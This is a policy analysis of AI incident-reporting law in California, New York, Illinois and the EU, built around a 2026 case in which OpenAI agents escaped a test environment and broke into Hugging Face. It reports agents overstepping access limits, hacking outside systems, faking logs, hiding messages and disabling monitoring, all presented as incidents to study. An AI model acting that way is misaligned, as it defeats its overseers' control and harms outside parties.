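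The exemption covers incident reports submitted to Cal OES, so an urgent disclosure to a county sheriff would need a different exemption, such as the one for police investigations. When California forwards a report to a federal agency, federal public-records law applies to that agency's copy. Before forwarding a report, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they may still send it.

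SB 53 also lacks the protection from regulators that the 2015 sharing act gives cyber threat indicators. It doesn't stop the attorney general from using an incident report as evidence. A developer that reports the hidden copy may therefore give the attorney general evidence that it didn't carry out the monitoring it promised in its safety framework, which is a separate violation. This could discourage candor, although a company that stays silent also risks a penalty.

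As written, SB 53 does little to help other companies prevent similar incidents, because other developers are not on the list of recipients. If the hidden copy exploited a weakness in monitoring software that five companies use, Cal OES would have no express authority to send them the report. It could alert a federal agency, which might then warn the companies, or the developer could warn them itself through the Frontier Model Forum.

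The public will receive much less information. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that even a brief description of an unusual incident could identify the company, so Cal OES may publish little more than counts. Cal OES must review every developer's report but may choose whether to review reports from the public, and the counts will exclude any reports it does not review.

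Developers and members of the public submit reports through a secure online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page places the portal under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and gives no figures on the reports received. The first annual report should include them. A low count would be hard to interpret because it could result from few harmful incidents, a narrow definition of "critical safety incident" or companies failing to report.

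### Employees who report their own company

Employees can provide some check on a company that stays silent. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees", who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects their disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent these disclosures.

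Under California's general whistleblower law, any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of SB 53 to a government agency. LawAI considers this an important gain because failing to report an incident is itself a violation. If managers decided that the hidden copy did not increase catastrophic risk enough to require a report, an engineer who reasonably disagreed could tell the attorney general.

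The theft of the weights would be harder to report, and the company has no duty to do so. To be protected for reporting it, a security engineer would need to show that the theft created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and would probably need to be a covered employee. The whistleblower chapter makes it easier to qualify as a covered employee because its own definition of a critical safety incident includes thefts of weights that cause only property loss. That broader definition doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

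Large frontier developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. They must give each person who reports a problem monthly updates and inform officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom that person accuses of wrongdoing. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

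LawAI finds several weaknesses in these protections. They exclude contractors, whom developers often hire for red-teaming, and outside firms that evaluate models. The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is hard to apply to a new and uncertain risk, and an employee who guesses wrong may lose protection. The labor commissioner's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, far below the $1 million limit elsewhere in the act, although the employee can also sue for damages. Cal OES is not a listed recipient for warnings about catastrophic risk, so an engineer who sent such a warning through the portal, without alleging a violation, might not have the same protection as one who went to the attorney general.

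### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The state first enacted a rather different law in December 2025, but IAPP's *The new frontier* says an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law, SB 315, closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

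The incidents that trigger a report are therefore nearly the same in all three states. The side-by-side comparison in KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* uses one description of a critical safety incident for all of them, and it covers the theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The states differ more in their reporting deadlines and in who receives the reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
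|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the usual report | Cal OES | An office that KPMG places in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |

New York's deadline is also harder to postpone. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that it has. California's 15 days begin with "discovering" the incident, a word the act doesn't define. If an engineer found the false log entries on a Monday and the company spent three weeks confirming what the model had done, it could argue in California that it discovered the incident only after those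 three weeks. In New York, the 72 hours would probably have started that Monday.

The 72-hour deadlines will matter most in practice for a developer subject to all three laws, since a company that has already written a report for New York gains little by delaying California's. But the first report can't contain much more than a suspicion and a description of the immediate response. If the incident involves deception, the developer may still be working out which of its records it can trust.

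New York asks for the same four items as California, according to IRMI, and also accepts reports from the public. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says the incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. It adds that a new state office called DIGIT opened the portal on 10 November 2026, initially for large developers to register.

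Illinois sends incident reports to its attorney general as well as its emergency agency. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) notes that summaries of internal-use risks go to the emergency agency. The public will also be able to report incidents, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The state's most distinctive addition is a mandatory independent audit. An auditor who examines a company's monitoring might find incidents that the company missed or chose not to report, which California's reporting form and deadline cannot uncover.

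Three states may soon hold confidential reports on the same event without knowing what the others have received. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share its reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. California could receive reports this way but might have trouble sharing its own, because the "appropriate state agencies" on its list of permitted recipients are probably California agencies.

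*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. This argument suits published safety frameworks, which each company can revise as its models change, better than it suits incident reporting, because the definition of an incident is itself a fixed rule and the state does not learn about events outside it. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

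### Replacing the state report with a federal one

SB 53 lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's once Cal OES has adopted a regulation designating that standard. The standard can be a federal law, regulation or guidance document. It must be substantially equivalent to California's incident-reporting requirements or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares to Cal OES that it will comply through the designated standard satisfies California's incident-reporting section as long as it meets that standard. Failing to meet it violates the California act.

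Cal OES can designate guidance that is voluntary under federal law. Suppose the Super Intelligence Force published a voluntary standard under which developers report deception by their models within five days. If Cal OES designated the standard and a developer opted in, the California attorney general could seek a penalty for a missed deadline, even if no federal agency could. The White House accord would not qualify in its current form because it contains no incident-reporting standard.

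But the federal standard doesn't have to require developers to send reports to California. If every developer opted in, Cal OES might receive no incident reports from developers and have none to aggregate in its annual summary. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, but it could struggle to judge how well a federal system works without seeing the reports.

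Congress could also override the state rules without California's consent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, explains that the bill would displace state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill would replace them with federal duties, but the essay warns that the ban on state rules doesn't depend on those duties. If a court struck down the federal duties, the ban could survive and leave no reporting requirement in place.

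SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. For example, if a defense contract forbade a developer to disclose how a model behaved on a classified system, the developer might not have to report an incident there to Cal OES.

### Which incidents the state should hear about

The Governor of California's announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) sets out recommendations from a state report written in consultation with Cal OES. They include expanding incident reporting and giving the state authority to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Under SB 53's current definition of a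 critical safety incident, a developer would have to report such an escape only if it caused the harm the act specifies or involved deception that met the act's conditions.

A broader definition would produce more reports, so sorting them well would matter more. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment and published eight days before the announcement, gives advice on how to implement SB 53. It counts the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years, and urges the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The authors have links to both sides of the reporting process, since one now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic.

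Officials need more than the act's four required items to triage a report. An official who reads that a model "circumvented internal monitoring" can't tell whether to call the developer that night or file the report for the annual summary. The official would also need to know whether the model is still running, what it could reach, whether other companies use the same software and whether anyone has preserved the logs. The act sets the four items as a minimum, so Cal OES could add these questions to its portal without new legislation, although it might need new authority to require developers to answer them.

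## Reporting serious incidents to the European Union's AI Office

The European Union began requiring frontier developers to report incidents in August 2025, five months before California did. Under the EU AI Act, reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The Act gives little detail on when companies must report or what reports should contain. A voluntary Code of Practice specifies both. It also covers some events that California's requirements do not, such as a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

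### Two duties for two kinds of company

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Providers must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to the national authorities that enforce the Act. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

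Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024). The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

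Suppose a German company sells a recruitment system built on an American developer's model, and a French employer finds that the system has been rejecting women because of their sex. The German company would have to report this to the French authority under Article 73. The American developer would have to report it to the AI Office under Article 55 if its model helped cause the discrimination, but it might not learn of the problem until the German company complained.

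If the American developer had built the recruitment system itself, the AI Office would generally receive both reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments published in July 2026, made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The recitals of the amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keep some systems under national authorities, particularly where a sector already has its own supervisor.

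For now, Article 55 matters much more than Article 73, which applies to few providers until the obligations for high-risk systems take effect. The Omnibus postponed those obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product laws.

The guidance has also focused on Article 73, the duty that matters less today. In September 2025, the Commission asked for comments on draft guidelines for that article (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft requires a report even when the causal link between the system and the harm is indirect. But the draft text (European Commission, 2025) expressly excludes Article 55, so developers of the most capable models can use it only by analogy.

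### What counts as a serious incident for a model

Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
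- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death counts as a serious incident, and so does unlawful discrimination that injures nobody, which makes the list much broader than California's. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of the list's terms undefined or loosely described, and that industry has criticized the resulting confusion.

Another difficulty is that the definition of a serious incident refers to an AI system, while Article 55 regulates models. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus what makes it usable, such as an interface, instructions and tools. The mismatch usually makes little difference, because most harm to users happens through a system. For example, if a chatbot's advice leads someone to take a fatal dose of a drug, the chatbot is the system, and its developer can trace the advice to the model.

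The definition is a poor fit for incidents that affect the model itself. If a thief copies a model's weights, no system has malfunctioned and none of the four outcomes has necessarily occurred. Even "serious harm to property" is debatable, because the developer still has its copy. One of the Act's recitals says a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". This suggests lawmakers wanted the duty to cover more than finished products, but the duty still requires a serious incident.

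Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy institute cep, concludes that the reporting duty therefore covers only models already on the market. However, the exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

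When an event stays inside the laboratory, cep's reading follows the text closely. It is weaker once a model reaches someone else's computers, because their owners never agreed to be part of a test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### What the Code of Practice adds

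A company can use the Code of Practice to show that it complies with Article 55. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and a talk published by FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, adds Microsoft and xAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duty but must show the AI Office another adequate way of meeting it.

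Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set the deadline for the initial report according to the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
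| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts on the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough. The deadline is shorter for a breach than for a death. An intruder may still be inside the network on the fifth day, and a quick report gives officials a chance to limit the damage.

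The cybersecurity category doesn't appear in Article 3(49), so the Code commits signatories to report events that the Act, read strictly, might not cover. The Code also applies throughout the model's "entire lifecycle", which would include the months before release. A signatory that failed to report a theft would break its commitment, but the AI Office might struggle to prove that it had also broken the law.

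The initial report has to cover:

- when the incident began and ended, as far as the company knows;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved, and what material shows its involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what the company recommends that the authorities do.

The company adds a root cause analysis as it learns more. The analysis covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company also reports related patterns from its monitoring, including data on near misses. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for AI safety, summarizes the later deadlines: an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days.

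This is far more than the four items California asks for. The company must also keep its incident records for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Signatories have to look for incidents beyond their own logs. They monitor press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and the companies that build on their models a clear way to report problems.

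On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, whose fields follow the Code's list (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The Commission also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. That should make it easier for a company's lawyers to approve an early report based on a suspicion. But the AI Office can still investigate what the report describes, and someone who sues the company can use the underlying facts.

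### A theft of model weights, day by day

Suppose a signatory discovers on Wednesday, 3 March 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of a model it sells in Europe. The company files each report on the last permitted day and resolves the incident in mid-May, when it has removed the intruder and closed the route they used.

| Day | Date | What is due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 March | Nothing yet, but the five-day limit starts | None |
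| 5 | 8 March | Initial report | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| 33 | 5 April | First update | Same |
| 61 | 3 May | Second update | Same |
| 72 | 14 May | Nothing, but the 60-day limit starts when the company resolves the incident | None |
| 132 | 13 July | Final report with root cause analysis | Same |

The company then keeps its records until at least July 2032.

In the initial report, the company would state when the intruder entered its network, which model they copied and which passwords it has changed. If it does not know who the intruder was or whether they have used the model, it can say so. By the first update, it might know that the intruder got in with a contractor's stolen login, and by the final report, it might know why nobody noticed the unusual volume of data leaving the network.

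If the company had not discovered the theft until day 40, the initial report would have been due on day 45. New harm can also trigger an earlier deadline. If the company learned on 23 March that the thief had used the model to wreck a power company's control system, it would have to report the damage by 25 March.

Other laws may require separate notices. If the intruder also took customers' personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would normally give the company 72 hours to tell a data protection authority. Article 73 of the AI Act wouldn't apply, because the theft of a general-purpose model's weights isn't an incident in a high-risk system.

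A company that hadn't signed the Code would have no fixed deadline for reporting the theft. It would have to report "without undue delay" if the theft was a serious incident, but it could argue that the theft didn't count as one until somebody suffered harm. If the stolen model had never been released, the company could also cite the exemption for research and testing.

### Who may see a report

Article 78 sets the Act's confidentiality rules, and Article 55 applies them to everything a provider submits under it. In the marked-up text of the amended Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), Article 78 binds the Commission, the market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify products and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They have to protect:

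- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion matters for a report that describes a working attack, because a government archive of such reports would be a valuable target.

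The Commission and national authorities may exchange information with each other and share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Other developers have no right to see a report. However, Article 78 preserves the authorities' powers to issue warnings, so the AI Office could tell developers that intruders were exploiting a particular server program without naming the company that discovered this.

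These rules restrict disclosure much more than use. Article 78 has no equivalent of the 2015 sharing act's limits on regulators, and the AI Office that receives a report can also propose a fine. The recitals of the Omnibus regulation set one narrow limit on use. If an AI system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, officials need the company's agreement to use information gathered under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or vice versa.

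Article 78 also doesn't exempt reports from the EU's public access law, Regulation 1049/2001. Any EU citizen or resident can ask for a document the Commission holds, including one a company sent it. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It also refuses if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favors release. If only part of the document is sensitive, the Commission has to release the rest.

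If a journalist asked for the March report, the Commission would normally consult the company first, unless the answer was obvious. It could then release the date of the theft but withhold the route the intruder took, or it might refuse to release any of the report. EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume that whole categories of documents, such as files in cartel cases, are confidential, and it could ask them to treat incident reports the same way. The journalist could challenge a refusal before the EU's General Court. Requesters have a better chance under European law than under California's blanket exemption, but companies can be less certain about what will stay secret.

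### Enforcement and the reports known so far

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not compel anyone to comply until a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

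The AI Office has used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and noted that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. The following month, the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

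Only one report to the AI Office is well established. OpenAI told the office about the July intrusion at Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a report on a separate incident at RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempts.

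News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there, partly to communicate with each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says, citing Reuters, that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had reported it. Euractiv says OpenAI had not. Both outlets refer to the same Commission warning that incident reporting is not just a "tick-box" exercise, so one of them may have misunderstood which report the spokesperson meant. Euractiv's later article distinguishes the three incidents and is probably more reliable.

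Nobody outside OpenAI and the authorities can answer the question, because the reports are confidential and the Commission publishes no list of them. When an incident is already public, the Commission could say whether it had received a report without revealing how to repeat the incident, as it did for RubyGems.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly, because OpenAI reported only the most serious of the three cases. This is plausible, but the Act allows a narrow reading. The wiki messages caused no demonstrated harm and the RubyGems facts are disputed, so neither case clearly led to one of the four outcomes in the Act's definition.

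### Reporting through the whistleblower tool

The AI Office also accepts reports from anyone professionally connected to a model provider. On 24 November 2025 the Commission opened an online tool where they can report suspected violations of the Act in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. Officials can ask anonymous reporters further questions through an encrypted inbox, which is useful when the first message contains only a suspicion.

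Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. It covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, whereas California's SB 53 excludes contractors. To be protected, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. If they are penalised at work and sue, the employer must prove that it had a good reason for the penalty other than the report.

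This protection may not cover staff in the United States, where most leading developers do much of their work. Each member state puts the directive into its own law, which an engineer in San Francisco may be unable to use against an American employer. SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient of protected disclosures. Many of the people who know most about an incident may therefore have weak protection if they report it to the AI Office.

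The tool is also for reporting violations, and an alarming event isn't always a violation. An engineer who saw a model escape a test without causing harm might have to describe it as a breach of Article 55's duty to control risks or its duty to secure the model, rather than as an unreported serious incident.

### Near misses and the capacity to read them

Each outcome in Article 3(49) is a harm that has already happened. Suppose a developer's coding agent finds an administrator's password and tries to use it to enter a European water company's control system, but the password has expired. Nobody is hurt and no system is breached, so the developer doesn't have to report it. Another company's agent might later try the same thing with a password that works.

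The Code covers near misses only indirectly. If the first developer later has a serious incident, its report should include near misses that seem connected to that incident. The Code also lists near misses among the reasons for a company to reassess its safety framework, the document that explains how it manages severe risks. Neither rule ensures that the AI Office hears about the expired password in time to warn anyone. The Next Web similarly points out, about the German wiki, that it isn't clear any deadline applies if a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no concrete damage.

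*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition of an incident, which includes events that could have caused harm. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, argued for a narrower definition in its response to the consultation on Article 73, urging the Commission to focus on genuinely serious harms (BSA, 2025). Supporters of that position can point to the limited staff of the AI Office, whose evaluation unit has 36 people according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

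The fear of too many reports is reasonable for Article 73, which will eventually apply to many companies, with products ranging from recruitment software to safety components. It is much less convincing for Article 55, because few companies build models with systemic risk. If 20 providers each sent a one-page list of near misses every month, the AI Office would receive 240 pages a year.

The kind of event matters more than the number of companies. Developers block huge numbers of harmful requests, and each one arguably "could have caused harm". If all of them counted, the expired password case would be hard to find among the failed jailbreaks. A narrower trigger could cover cases in which a model, without being asked, got past one of its developer's controls or tried to enter an outside system. That would include the wiki and water company cases but exclude requests the model refused.

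The AI Office can already obtain some of this information without a wider reporting duty, as its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show. But it sent those questions after the incidents had become public. Outside researchers found the agents on the wiki and at RubyGems, and a request for information does little to uncover an event that neither the Office nor the developer has noticed.

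## How the channels handled the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it before either company knew whose models were responsible. Most of what outsiders then learned came from the two companies' statements. California officials said OpenAI had no duty to report the event to the state, and it is uncertain whether European law required a report.

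### Who learned what, and when

Most of the dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a blog post that OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July and updated twice, and OpenAI's later technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in a hacking test, and on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's responders |
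| 6 July | OpenAI reported a software flaw that its agents had exploited | JFrog, the software's maker |
| 11–13 July | Agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Nobody at OpenAI |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion | Law enforcement agencies and outside forensic specialists |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it | The public |
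| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Both companies |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests | OpenAI's responders |
| 20 July | The companies compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same incident | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
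| 28 July | OpenAI added that the models had used four accounts on four other services | The public, with direct notices to the services' owners |

The programmer Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the first contact between the companies to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. In both accounts, OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim.

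OpenAI's July post says that its own security team discovered the anomalous activity. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI's technical report says that nothing connected the alert to Hugging Face at the time. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. As KQED notes, it had shut the intrusion down days before OpenAI made the connection.

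The 2015 sharing act was in force that month and protects exchanges like this comparison of credentials and server names. If the companies had compared server names earlier, on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped its tests before 19 July, when agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. But the technical report does not give the date when Hugging Face found the server name, so Hugging Face may not have had it to share on 17 July.

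OpenAI did not publicly name the owners of the four accounts. Modal Labs, a cloud company, came forward and said that an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's report specifies that the agent broke into a customer's application running on Modal and that Modal's own platform was not breached. Telling the owners privately let them secure their accounts without publicity, but it left other customers of the unnamed services to rely on those services for any warning.

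Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Anthropic eventually reported four escapes. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's announcement led its competitors to search their own records or publish what they already knew. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the May takeover of the German wiki, which OpenAI had not made public.

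### California's four triggers

At a hearing of the state Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither statement covers the law's four kinds of critical safety incident individually, but three are easy to rule out.

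The first requires unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury. The agents took data and code from Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt.

The second requires a catastrophic risk to materialize. The intrusion fits part of the definition of such a risk well, because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But Hugging Face only had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which is far below the law's threshold for casualties or property damage.

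The third is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but again nobody was hurt.

The fourth, a model's deception of its developer, comes much closer to applying. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) described each of its elements as uncertain. The public did not know then whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a review of the models' behavior. According to Mission Local, the review found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception considerably easier to show than it was when Snow testified.

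The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability and not to elicit deception.

The last condition is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the limited damage at Hugging Face fell far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, and its technical report describes the abilities its models showed as a critical shift in the security landscape. An official could reasonably have concluded from those statements that the condition was met. Snow's answer was defensible on 10 August, but the state had good reason to reconsider it after the review came out.

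The New York and Illinois laws would have raised the same doubts had they been in force.

If California law had required a report, OpenAI would have had until 4 August, counting 15 days from 20 July. By 21 July OpenAI had published more than the law's four required items, so a duty to report would have added little. Such a duty would matter more for an incident with no outside victim to announce it.

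OpenAI disclosed such a case in early October, saying that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This fits the deception category better than the Hugging Face intrusion does, because the agents were in ordinary internal use. Whether OpenAI also reported it to Cal OES is confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

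### Whether the European duty reached an unreleased model

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office of the intrusion, as Euractiv reported in September. It is harder to say whether OpenAI had to.

The main obstacle is that the AI Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The model responsible for most of the intrusion was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Specialists disagree about whether the exclusion still applies once a model reaches someone else's systems.

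But OpenAI's technical report describes a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on it executed code on one of Hugging Face's production machines and read data from a private dataset. OpenAI had removed some of the model's safeguards for the test, but it was still testing a version of a product it sells. If GPT-5.6 was on the European market by then, the exclusion gives OpenAI a much weaker defense for that model's part in the intrusion.

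OpenAI could still have argued that no "serious incident" had occurred. The intrusion caused no death or injury, and nobody has shown serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Rebuilding a few groups of servers may not amount to serious harm to property. If the agents obtained personal data, the intrusion might have infringed a fundamental right. But when Hugging Face published its disclosure, it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

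OpenAI's duty to report is clearer under the Code of Practice, which it signed, because the Code also covers models before release. OpenAI suspected its models' involvement on 20 July, so its initial report was due by 25 July under the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI's July post doesn't mention a regulator, and it is unclear when the AI Office learned of the intrusion. The Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August, so a late report would have carried little immediate risk for OpenAI.

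The European report could eventually be useful to the US government. Arnold and Llerena point out that the US could learn details of an incident at an American company from the EU if it negotiated a confidentiality agreement.

### What a confidential exchange could have carried

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement would have let OpenAI share most of what it learned. The models' hacking fits the agreement's category for dangerous capabilities, and the weaknesses in the test environment could count as vulnerabilities. The category for threats fits less well because the models were the attackers.

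OpenAI's July post doesn't mention any sharing through the Forum. Members keep their exchanges confidential, so the omission is only weak evidence that none took place. Hugging Face is not a member and would not have received a warning sent only through that channel.

A warning would have been most useful before the intrusion. In late May, OpenAI could have told Anthropic and Meta that its agents were getting around the limits on their internet access and suggested they check their own test environments. By early July, it could have added that agents were leaving messages for one another. No law required it to tell them. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not yet grasped the significance of those messages. The company admits some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. An information-sharing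 agreement, whatever its confidentiality rules, can't help with a warning sign that the company itself has misjudged.

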